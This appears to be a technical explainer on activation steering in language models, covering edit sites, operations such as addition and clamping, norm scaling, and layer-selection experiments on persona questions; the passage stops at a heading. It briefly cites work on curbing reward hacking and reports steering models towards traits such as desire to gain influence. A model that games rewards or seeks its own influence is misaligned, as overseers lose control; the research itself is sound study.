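# Activation steering across layers, attention heads and their components

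## Where and how a model's activations can be steered

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior by editing its *activations*, the internal vectors it computes while it runs. The prompt and the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same. At some point between the input and the prediction of the next word, code alters an activation, and the computation continues from the altered version. Researchers have used these methods to make models more truthful, less sycophantic, quicker to refuse or more cheerful.

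Steering a model's activations requires choosing where to edit them and which operation to apply. The usual choice, adding a fixed vector at a single layer, is a sensible default. But a model has thousands of other places to edit, several other operations are available, and an operation's effect depends on where it is applied.

### One token through one layer

The standard type of language model, the *transformer*, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model often used in steering experiments, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is the token's *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

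Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, write out the steps inside a layer. Slightly simplified, and without the position information that models mix into queries and keys, they run as follows for a token whose residual stream on entry is x:

1. The layer rescales x to a standard size. The result is the *attention input*.
2. Each of the layer's *attention heads* multiplies the attention input by three learned matrices. This gives a *query* q, a *key* k and a *value* u, each with 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.
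3. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. Token i gets a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√128), and the weights sum to one. The weighted average of the values is the *head output*.
4. A fourth matrix maps each head output back to 4,096 numbers. The sum over all heads is the *attention output* a, and the stream becomes x + a.
5. The layer rescales the stream again and feeds it to the *MLP*, a small network that transforms each token's vector without looking at other tokens. The stream becomes x + a + m, where m is the *MLP output*, and this is the next layer's x.

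From step 1 on, every italicized term except the heads and the MLP names a vector that code can intercept. These vectors and the residual stream make up eight kinds of site. The query and key together determine where a head takes its information from (the *QK circuit*), while the value and output matrix determine what it copies (the *OV circuit*).

A model can be steered at many sites, and edits at some sites affect more heads than edits at others. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 1,024 head outputs. But each layer has only eight keys and eight values, according to the model comparison in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), so four heads share each one and an edit to a single value affects all four. In Qwen2.5 7B, seven heads share each value, while in the older Llama 2 7B each head has its own.

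Some of these sites are also equivalent when steering adds a vector. If x is the residual stream entering the layer and a is the attention output, adding αv to the attention output gives x + (a + αv). This equals (x + a) + αv, the result of adding the same vector to the residual stream halfway through the layer. Adding a vector to the MLP output is similarly equivalent to adding it to the stream at the layer's end. Gemma 2 is an exception because it rescales these outputs before adding them to the stream. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that adding vectors to sub-layer outputs strongly amplified a persona only at particular attention layers, around layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Given the equivalence, these differences must come from the vectors and the depth. The equivalence fails for operations that depend on the current activation. For example, setting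 a component of the attention output to 5 does not set that component of the stream to 5, because x is still added to it.

An edit at one token can also affect later tokens. During generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *KV cache* and reuses them for each new token. Editing the residual stream at one token changes the keys and values that later layers compute for it, and later tokens then use these changed keys and values.

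### Making a steering vector

The most common recipe is a subtraction, the *difference in means*. One collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at the chosen site, usually at the last token because only that vector has the whole text behind it. Then

d = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

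Dividing d by its length gives a *steering vector* v of length one. Raj, for example, computed a separate sycophancy vector for every layer from 900 questions, each with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and their averages were (4, 1, 7) with the behaviour and (1, 1, 3) without it. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The *projection* of an activation h onto v is the dot product h·v, which measures how far h extends along v. For h = (2, 9, 1), the projection is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

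Subtracting one group's activations from the other's cancels what the groups have in common and keeps every other difference, wanted or not. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector for talking speed in text-to-speech systems, which generate sound tokens much as a language model generates words. They used software to make sped-up and slowed-down versions of the same recordings, so speaker and wording cancelled exactly when they compared the two. When they compared naturally fast with naturally slow speech instead, the words differed between the groups, and in one system the gap between fast and slow speech along the resulting direction was six times smaller.

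### Five operations

Let v have length one and let p = h·v be the projection before the edit.

| Operation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | p + α |
| Clamp to c | h + (c − p)v | c |
| Floor at τ | h + max(0, τ − p)v | p or τ, whichever is larger |
| Cap at τ | h − max(0, p − τ)v | p or τ, whichever is smaller |
| Removal | h − pv | 0 |

The right-hand column follows from v·v = 1. All five operations move the activation along v and leave every perpendicular component unchanged. For example, adding 3v to the toy activation gives (3.8, 9, 3.4), which has a projection of 5 onto v and keeps the 9.

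Addition pushes every token by the same amount, α, called the *steering strength*. A clamp pushes each token by whatever amount brings it to the target, and that amount is negative for a token already past it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares addition with two one-sided clamps, which act only on tokens above a threshold (a cap) or below one (a floor). The paper uses the name *activation capping* only for the cap and calls the other an activation floor. However, the name "activation capping" comes from earlier experiments on a model's Assistant persona, where it referred to a floor.

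Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a variant of the floor with different threshold and target values. If a token's projection falls below the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, the method moves it to a point inside the honest range. It leaves all other tokens unchanged.

Clamping removes differences between tokens along v, which addition preserves. Adding 3 to two tokens' projections of 2 and 4 gives 5 and 7, which still differ by 2. Clamping both to 5 makes the tokens identical along v, so any information the model stored there is lost. Floors and caps remove differences only between projections beyond the threshold.

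Removing a direction sets the activation's projection onto it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Verdini and colleagues found that the average activation for normal-speed speech was not midway between the averages for slow and fast speech. They therefore measured projections from the normal-speed average, and report that skipping this step would shift the operating point by an amount that varies by model.

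The same speech experiments compared addition with clamping, using the same direction, layer and intensity for both. From a neutral state, both rules start with the same push. When addition was used to slow speech strongly in the Qwen3-TTS system, 92% of the generations never ended, and a transcription program got 86% of the words wrong. With clamping, every generation ended and the error was 8.6%, close to the 6.6% for unsteered speech. Additive pushes compounded from token to token because the model continues from its own steered output. At moderate speeds, the better rule depended on the system, so the result favours clamping only for strong edits.

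### Pushing once, pushing four times, clamping four times

Pushes can also compound from layer to layer within a single token. Suppose an activation whose projection onto v is 2 passes through four layers. The table below lists its projection after each layer, with any edit made after the layer's own contribution. The layers add nothing along v in the middle column, and each layer subtracts 1 in the right-hand column.

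| Edit | Layers that leave v alone | Layers that each subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0, −1, −2 |
| Add 3 at the first layer only | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Add 3 at every layer | 5, 8, 11, 14 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Clamp to 5 at every layer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Repeated addition accumulates, so four pushes of 3 add 12 in total, whatever the layers do. Repeated clamping resets the projection to the same value each time. In the middle column, the clamp moves the projection by 3 at the first layer and doesn't change it after that, so clamping four times has the same effect as pushing once. In the right-hand column, the clamp moves the projection by 4 at the first layer and by 1 at each later layer, for a total of 7.

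Adding the same vector at four layers instead of one therefore changes both the number of places steered and the total amount added. Dividing the strength by four would keep the total fixed, so that only the number of places changes. If each push is 0.75 and the layers don't otherwise change the projection onto v, the projection rises to 2.75, 3.5, 4.25 and then 5, the same value the single push reached.

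The constant pull in the table lowers the projection but leaves the effect of a single push intact. The projection ends at 1 with the push and would have ended at −2 without it, so the full difference of 3 remains. A pull that grows with the projection would reduce that difference. If every layer halved the component along v, a difference of 3 would shrink to about 0.4 after three more layers.

In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push along a happiness direction at a single layer was detectable at that layer but faded within a few more and left the model's behaviour unchanged. Pushes at eight successive layers lasted to the output. Layers may typically oppose or reinforce a direction depending on their depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes to the residual stream with what the stream already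 contains. Layers in much of the first half of the network tended to write against the existing contents, and around the middle they switched to strengthening them. That measurement covers the stream as a whole, so a particular steering direction could behave differently.

### Why the same strength means different things at different layers

In the example, a push of 3 counted the same at every layer. In a real model it does not, because the residual stream gets longer as it goes. It is a sum, and sums of vectors tend to grow. If a layer adds f to a stream x, the new squared length is

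‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·f + ‖f‖².

The total rises even when f is perpendicular to x and the middle term is zero. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that only updates that consistently point against the stream could prevent this, which is unlikely in thousands of dimensions. With n perpendicular updates of equal length, the stream's length, or *norm*, grows as √n. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides by √n to keep the norm bounded.

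The norm of the residual stream can grow faster than √n. In GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found an increase of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly fivefold. Their favoured explanation, which they present as a guess, is that the rescaling at the entrance to each sub-layer makes an old component hard to cancel precisely but easy to outweigh by writing slightly larger new ones. In some of the models they checked, however, the norm fell over part of the depth.

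The rescaling is also why the effect of a steering vector depends on its size relative to the stream. Later layers receive the stream at a standard size, so they respond mainly to its direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but turns a stream of length 250 by only a little over 2 degrees.

One remedy is to express the size of the steering vector as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses h + α‖h‖v, so α = 0.1 means a tenth of the current norm. Raj keeps the ordinary α but also reports the ratio of the added vector's norm to the average activation norm at that layer. Herbster and colleagues measure α in units of the distance between the two group averages along the steering direction, so α = 1 moves an activation by that distance.

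These units can differ greatly. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the average norms at layers 22 to 24 ran from about 244 to 391, while the difference-in-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A push of one full norm would have been about seven times as long as those vectors. Using a fraction of the norm does not make models fully comparable either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scaled by the norm and still used fractions ten times smaller for Gemma, which has a far larger residual stream, than for Llama and Qwen. They instead compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

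Very large pushes fail at any layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a reason by expressing the final stream as the sum of the original stream at the edited layer, the added vector αv, and everything later layers add. Those layers rescale their input, so their contribution stays bounded however large α becomes. Past some strength, αv outweighs the other terms, and the model's prediction hardly depends on the prompt. This is one way steering can cause *collapse*, the breakdown of steered text into repetition or incoherence.

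### Readable is not the same as causal

To choose where to steer, people often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations at a site whether a property is present. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from those activations, but not that changing them would change the model's behaviour. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, and later layers may never use what it found, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

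Editing a model's activations provides causal evidence of how they affect its output. If adding a direction changes the output, this shows that later layers respond to more of it, while if removing the direction changes the output, this shows that the model was relying on what was there. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the one from another run, so it uses values the model really produces. All of these edits need a control, such as a random vector of equal length, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output.

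A probe can accurately detect a property at layers where steering has little effect on it. Verdini and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish fast speech from slow almost perfectly at nearly every layer of all three systems, but steering had almost no effect in the early layers, worked best around half depth and weakened again towards the output. Probe scores don't help in choosing a layer to steer when they are close to the maximum at every layer.

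Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested emotion directions in three models that accept text, sound and images. The best layer for reading emotion was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the best layer for steering it. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering towards joy at layer 27, the best layer for reading, raised a classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as a random vector. The headline 26-fold advantage for steering elsewhere compares layer 27 alone with four layers steered together, each at full strength. Steering only layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, but with 30 prompts the confidence interval just touched zero. They also describe the best steering depth as stable across architectures, which seems premature. One of the three models, MiniCPM-o-4.5, barely responded when they steered four of its layers, so the location of its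 peak may mean little.

At a single layer, the direction that best separates two groups can also differ from the difference in their means. A probe that separates the groups well gives little weight to coordinates that vary widely within each group. Suppose the group means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the variance within each group is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear probe then points along (1/9, 1), while the difference in means is (1, 1). Steering along the probe direction therefore moves the first coordinate only a ninth as far as the second, even though the group means differ equally in both.

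Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96 to 98% of the time, against 60 to 89% for the difference in means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so a good probe is sometimes a good steering vector too.

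Probes can also be made better for steering at a small loss of accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median gain in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Much of the information the unrestricted probes had used could be read from the activations but had little effect on later computation.

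## Steering one, three or all layers on persona questions

The oldest way to choose a layer to steer is to try them all. *Contrastive activation addition* (Rimsky et al., 2024) adds a difference-in-means vector at a single layer. Finding that layer involves steering each one in turn, measuring the behaviour on held-out examples and keeping the layer that works best. Each behaviour needs its own sweep.

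In a model with 32 layers, testing each layer alone takes 32 trials, but there are 496 pairs, 4,960 triples and more than 200,000 sets of five. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, thought that steering a single layer brought limited gains and that searching every set was impractical. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, searched every set of up to three layers, which let them compare rules that need little compute with the best possible choice.

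### The questions and the two doses

The steered models were Llama 3 8B and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B, each with 32 layers. The questions came from Anthropic's persona evaluations, which ask a model to accept or reject statements about character traits. For conscientiousness, the trait-consistent answer to "It is important to be organized and tidy" is yes, and to "I am flighty and irresponsible" it is no. Yes and no are trait-consistent equally often. The other five traits were Christian belief, belief in one's own consciousness, and the desires to create allies, to maximise one's impact on the world and to become smarter. Each trait had 700 questions for making the steering vectors, 200 for fitting the selection rules and 100 for testing.

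The measure was the probability of the trait-consistent answer, counting only yes and no as possible answers. The *lift* is the change in this probability due to steering, in percentage points. Many questions left almost no room for lift, because without steering Llama already gave the trait-consistent answer a probability of at least 99% on 42% of the test questions, and Aya did so on 80%. That left 350 "movable" questions for Llama and 120 for Aya, with only eight for one Aya trait.

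The vectors kept their natural length, so adding one at α = 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two group averages. Nelwan and Wicaksono used two schedules for steering K layers. The uniform schedule sets α = 1 at every layer, so the total dose rises with K. The other sets α = 1/√K, which gives 0.58 for three layers and 0.18 for all 32.

The square root would keep the dose constant if the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, because K perpendicular vectors of length α sum to a vector of length α√K. But the vectors at layers 13 to 19, where steering worked best, had an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya (parallel vectors have a cosine of 1, perpendicular ones 0). Much of this overlap arises because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the difference in means after a layer is the previous layer's difference plus the new layer's contribution.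 Steering two neighbouring layers therefore adds much of the same vector twice.

For K vectors of equal length with average pairwise cosine c, the combined push is α√(K + K(K − 1)c) times as long as a single vector, ignoring any changes made by later layers. With c = 0.65, steering three layers gives 2.6 times the single-layer push under the uniform schedule and 1.5 times under the square-root schedule. The push still grows with the number of layers under the square-root schedule, but more slowly.

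### Greedy choice against exhaustive search

The exhaustive search steered each test question with each of the 4,960 triples in turn and kept the one with the highest lift. This gives an upper limit for K = 3, but the method is unusable in practice because it needs the right answer to score each attempt.

The greedy rule steers each layer l alone, measures the lift mₗ(x) on question x, and picks the K layers with the largest lift. This takes 32 trials per question instead of 4,960, but it never tests the chosen layers in combination.

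Over all test questions, the greedy rule came within 2.6 points of the exhaustive ceiling for every trait, model and schedule, and usually within one point. On movable questions, it recovered 93 to 100% of the ceiling on Llama but 68 to 98% on Aya. The largest shortfall in points was for conscientiousness on Aya, where the greedy rule's lift was 32.1 points and the ceiling was 40.3.

The greedy rule would fail badly if layers with weak individual effects became strong in combination. Nelwan and Wicaksono checked for this by measuring synergy, the extra effect of steering two layers together beyond their separate effects. This was a few thousandths of probability, about a hundredth of the individual effects. On Llama, synergy was lower when the two layers' vectors were more parallel, with a rank correlation of about −0.5, as expected if parallel vectors partly have the same effect. On Aya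 the correlation was close to zero, so overlap between the vectors explains less there.

In a third of Llama's best triples and 61% of Aya's, one layer was among the bottom three, where steering had almost no effect, so these triples were effectively pairs. That layer added an average of 0.02 points on Llama and 0.15 on Aya to the best pair's result. An active third layer from the middle of the network added an average of 8.0 points on Llama and 7.3 on Aya. These last two averages cover only the questions for which the search selected an active third layer, so they overstate what a third layer would add on a question picked at random.

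The padding also helps explain why the greedy and exhaustive triples often differed but produced similar lifts. One layer usually accounted for most of the lift. For every trait and model, the layer with the largest individual effect also received the most credit within the exhaustive triple in at least 91% of cases.

On 155 of the 206 test questions where the models strongly opposed the trait, no selection method, not even exhaustive search, changed their answer.

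### More layers, larger dose

The table below compares choosing layers separately for each question with using one fixed set for a whole trait. Each fixed set contains the K layers with the highest average individual effects. These layers were chosen using the test answers, so the fixed sets are better than a real user could expect. The figures are lifts under the uniform schedule, averaged over the six traits and all test questions. The per-question columns use the greedy rule up to K = 3 and an approximate search for K = 4 and K = 5.

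| Layers steered | Llama, fixed set | Llama, per question | Aya, fixed set | Aya, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.8 | +9.9 | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| 2 | +8.9 | +15.2 | +2.7 | +3.5 |
| 3 | +4.4 | +17.8 | +2.4 | +3.9 |
| 4 | −4.0 | +17.6 | −0.1 | +4.8 |
| 5 | −11.0 | +17.7 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| All 32 | −26.2 | | −0.4 | |

Fixed sets of layers worked best with two layers and did worse with more. Much of the harm came from the total amount of steering. On Llama, steering four fixed layers at α = 1 lowered the probability by 4.0 points, but steering four at α = 1/√4 = 0.5 raised it by 10.1 points.

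Fluency also depended on the dose. After each answer, the model wrote a 200-token explanation, and the smaller GPT-2 medium scored its *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. With four fixed layers on Llama, perplexity rose by an average of 143 points at full dose and 3 at half dose. Of the 942 severe failures, in which perplexity rose by more than 100 points, 915 involved one trait, the desire to create allies, on Llama at full dose. Failures in this group increased from 30 at three layers to 624 at five. The typical trait did not collapse at five layers, so an average over traits is a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

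Steering all 32 layers at α = 1 lowered Llama's probability of giving trait-consistent answers by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait, and ruined the text. One explanation consisted entirely of exclamation marks. Steering the same layers at α = 1/√32 raised the probability by 8 to 12 points. For Aya, neither strength changed the probability by more than 1.2 points on any trait.

Aya could respond strongly to steering. On one question, about promoting technologies that would increase its own influence, steering layers 17, 19 and 20 raised the probability of a yes from almost zero to 97%. Steering all 32 layers, including those three, raised it to only 1%. Nelwan and Wicaksono picked this question to illustrate a success, so it is not typical, but it shows that steering the other 29 layers can cancel the effect of steering the best three. Near-zero synergy between pairs of layers therefore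 doesn't predict the effect of steering every layer. Nelwan and Wicaksono tentatively suggest that Aya resisted steering because steering a layer shifted its answer scores about a tenth as much as it shifted Llama's.

### When choosing layers means choosing an answer

A fixed set applies the same push to questions that need opposite answers. On Llama, the fixed sets raised the probability of the right answer by about 10 to 19 points where that answer was yes, and lowered it where the answer was no. The answer word should not matter, because the vector should represent the trait and not the word "yes". Nelwan and Wicaksono suggest that the vectors may retain some bias towards the literal answer words, though their data do not establish this.

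The damage was mostly to questions the models already got right. Among 419 questions where the right answer was "no" and the unsteered model was at least 99% sure of it, steering three fixed layers lowered the probability of "no" in 95.5% of cases, by an average of 14.7 points over the group, and turned 12.4% of the answers wrong. Most of the lost probability went to "yes" rather than to unrelated words, so steering was reversing answers, not making the text incoherent. A model that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so steering a fixed set of layers can make it less accurate than leaving it unsteered. Over 2,400 tests at five layers, the fixed sets turned 249 correct answers wrong and corrected 228 wrong ones. The greedy per-question rule turned no correct answers wrong.

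But the greedy rule uses the right answer to choose layers. It keeps whichever layers raise that answer, so it can select layers that favour yes for one question and no for another. Part of its advantage over a fixed set of layers could therefore come from using the answer rather than from anything specific to the question.

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested whether individual questions have their own best layers by steering each question with the best layers of a different one. On Llama, when steering the desire to maximise impact, a question's own layers gave a lift of 33.0 points. Layers from another question with the same answer gave 30.0, and layers from a question with the opposite answer gave 13.0. A question's own layers beat same-answer layers for every trait in both models, by 1.8 to 6.2 points on Llama and 4.4 to 9.8 on Aya. Individual questions do have their own best layers, but on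 Llama those layers give most of the same benefit on any question with the same answer.

The same issue arose with the method they built for actual use. This is a small network that reads an embedding of the question (a vector summarising its meaning) and ranks the 32 layers without access to the answer. They trained it on the greedy rule's individual effects. At K = 3 and α = 1, it recovered 93% of the exhaustive lift on Llama and 66% on Aya. The Aya estimate has a wide uncertainty range (51 to 78%) because few questions were movable.

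They then compared it with a much cruder method that used only two fixed triples, one for questions whose trait-consistent answer is yes and one for questions where it is no. A simple classifier predicted which kind each question was and was wrong 3.4% of the time. The lifts below are averages over movable questions and both schedules, with three layers steered.

| Choice of layers | Llama | Aya |
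|---|---|---|
| One fixed triple | 22.6 | 13.4 |
| Two fixed triples, chosen by predicted answer | 25.9 | 17.5 |
| A ranking predicted for each question | 26.3 | 13.8 |
| Exhaustive search for each question | 28.1 | 18.4 |

Using two layer triples instead of one closes about 61% of the gap to exhaustive search on Llama and 83% on Aya. The detailed ranking does slightly better on Llama and clearly worse on Aya. Finding the two triples took 155 times as many trials as collecting the ranker's training data. With equal numbers of trials, the ranker did better in eight of twelve comparisons on Llama and in none on Aya. Much of the apparent benefit of choosing layers for each question therefore comes from predicting the right answer.

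It also weakens the practical case for steering on this task. If a classifier can predict the trait-consistent answer, a program could print that answer without steering the model. Steering is useful only if it also changes what the model writes beyond yes or no.

The predicted answer can also be used to decide when to stop adding layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono added layers in ranked order and, in most cases, stopped when the next one raised the probability of the predicted answer by less than a tenth of a point. This used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya, and kept nearly all the lift from steering three. On the fragile combination, Llama and the desire to create allies, it halved the increase in perplexity but also cut the lift from 15.9 points to 10.6. For Llama's other traits, stopping early did not make the text more fluent.

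### Rules that avoid the sweep

Several methods try to predict the best layers without trial steering, using only the activations already collected for the steering vector. The LayerNavigator method of Sun and colleagues gives each layer the score D + C. D, or *discriminability*, is the share of the variation along the steering direction that lies between the two groups rather than within them. C, or *consistency*, is the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference vectors of the individual example pairs. A high score means that the groups are well separated and the difference vectors point in similar directions.

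Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that neither term measures how widely the individual difference vectors are spread. They rescale every coordinate to a standard spread, treat the vectors as points, and score a layer by the total length of the shortest network connecting them. More variation between examples raises this score but lowers discriminability, so the two criteria can rank layers in opposite orders.

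The experiments covered six persona tasks on five models, steering one, two or three layers. In the main comparison, a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every difference vector to length one beat LayerNavigator in ten of fifteen cases, tied in one and lost in four. This rescaling discards the differences in length that the theory behind TopoSteer emphasises. With the lengths kept, TopoSteer won seven, tied one and lost seven, so the results support the variant more than the theory. The variant's largest gains were on Qwen2.5 3B, where with three layers it reached 79.7% against LayerNavigator's 66.2%. The full-length version reached only 61.1%, below the unsteered model's 64.3%.

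Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores on the already steered model. With up to three layers, this changed the averages for LayerNavigator and full-length TopoSteer by at most 2.4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

The unsteered and LayerNavigator averages for Llama 3 8B are almost identical in this experiment and Nelwan and Wicaksono's, so the two sets of results can be put side by side. The figures are average probabilities of the trait-consistent answer with three layers steered at α = 1.

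| Rule | Information used | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 77.6% |
| Highest average individual effects | Trial steering and test answers | 82.0% |
| Discriminability alone | Activations | 84.1% |
| Random layers | None | 85.8% |
| TopoSteer, full lengths | Activations | 85.9% |
| LayerNavigator | Activations | 86.4% |
| Ranking predicted per question | Trial steering on training questions | 94.2% |
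| Greedy per question | Trial steering and each question's answer | 95.3% |

The scores computed from activations barely improve on random layers, and discriminability alone does worse than random. So does the fixed set of layers with the best individual effects, because three strong pushes in the same direction do more harm to questions that need the opposite answer. The large improvement comes from choosing layers separately for each question. Nelwan and Wicaksono found the same advantage when they extended the experiment to all 135 traits in Anthropic's collection, where their ranking beat LayerNavigator on at least 132 traits in Llama and 122 in Aya. Given the result with two routed triples, though, much of the improvement from choosing layers for each question probably comes from knowing the answer.

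Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) had introduced per-question selection in *Where to Steer*, originally for one layer. They steered each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured *steerability*, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. In their toy model, steering the first layer improves the behaviour for two inputs and worsens it for two others, while steering the second layer does the reverse. The best layer also varied by question in real models, though less starkly. Across 13 behaviours, a question's best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen1.5 14B.

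Always knowing the best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues' predictor, which like the later ranking takes an embedding of the question as input, raised it by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen over a fixed layer chosen by a full sweep. When they steered the top two predicted layers instead of one, multiple-choice results improved further with ordinary difference-in-means vectors but fell with vectors generated separately for each question. They compared the predictor only with fixed layers, so it is unknown how much of its gain comes from predicting the answer. Nelwan and Wicaksono did not run this predictor, so the two methods have not been compared directly.

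Separation between groups may still be useful for choosing a single layer. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that d′, which measures how well the two groups separate along the steering direction, reliably identifies the best layer. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, however, choosing a single layer by discriminability, a similar measure, did worse than chance in three of five models. For steering the language a model writes in, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes using a layer where the vectors for different languages share as much as they differ. This rule needs many related vectors, so it has no direct counterpart for a single persona trait.

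### From yes and no to open text

The persona-question experiments measure which of two words a model prefers in a fixed prompt format. But a model can answer yes to a statement of belief and then explain that, as an AI, it has no beliefs. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore had another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judge the written explanations. An explanation counted as endorsing the trait only if it was coherent, agreed with the answer and clearly expressed the trait.

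Their per-question ranking raised the endorsement rate from 48% to 64% on Llama and from 34% to 45% on Aya. But the methods that did best on yes-or-no probability did not do best here. On Llama, LayerNavigator's fixed layers reached 65% and the exhaustive search only 58%. On Aya, the exhaustive search left endorsement at 35%, close to the unsteered 34%, while the fixed layers with the best average effects raised it to 49%. The layers that most raise the probability of a one-word answer can therefore leave the explanation that follows almost unchanged, though no people checked the judge's ratings and the comparison covers only two models and six traits.

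## What later layers do to a steering vector

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream's running total, but later layers can add outputs that oppose it, turn it into changes along other directions, or carry its effect to other tokens. Its effect on the output therefore depends on the later layers as well as on the vector.

### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained their steering vectors instead of computing them from example texts. For each layer in turn, they added a vector of zeros to the residual stream at that layer's output, froze the model's weights and let training change only the vector. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model wrote 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a program checked the final answers. Each solution's *advantage* was its reward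 minus the average for that problem. Training then moved the vector in the direction

average of [advantage × ∇ log(probability of the solution)],

which makes better-than-average solutions more likely. The score of the trained vector indicates how much a fixed push at that layer can achieve. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with answers sampled at random from the model's predictions unless stated otherwise.

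| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| No steering, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights retrained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Much of the gain comes from making the model less random. Always choosing the most likely token, without steering, closes about a third of the gap to full retraining in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. But a single vector in the middle of Qwen adds far more than that. The choice of layer mattered little among Qwen's first 23 layers, which each gave 35 to 40%. Layers 23 and 24 gave only 21%, and Sinii and colleagues traced this failure to the rescaling at the input to layer 25.

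### With no layers left, and with one

Only the conversion to token scores follows the last layer, so a vector added there raises the scores of the tokens it points towards. In Qwen, that token was "To", and nearly all of the effect fell on the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of the prompt without steering the model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. When the model always picked the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked even better than the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps acting after the first word.

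A vector added at the penultimate layer still passes through one more layer. To find out which parts of that layer the gain depended on, Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in it. Adding it after the whole layer reduced the gain to about that of the last-layer vector. Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen, so much of the gain came through the MLP. They then kept the vector out of the attention input except for the query, key or value of a single head. Adding it to any one query or key made little difference, but adding it to the value of one head restored the full gain.

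That head did not need to look anywhere in particular. The same vector reaches every token, so it shifts every value by the same amount s′. Since the attention weights wᵢ sum to one,

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ + s′) = Σ wᵢuᵢ + s′.

The head's output shifts by s′ regardless of the attention weights, and the head acts as a fixed matrix that turns the steering vector into another vector that the MLP receives as input. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and the MLP worked just as well.

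In Llama, about 70% of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention. No single head, query, key or value accounted for the rest, so several heads may contribute together. Attention may also be unnecessary, because a vector trained for insertion after attention again matched the penultimate-layer vector.

### How a push drifts

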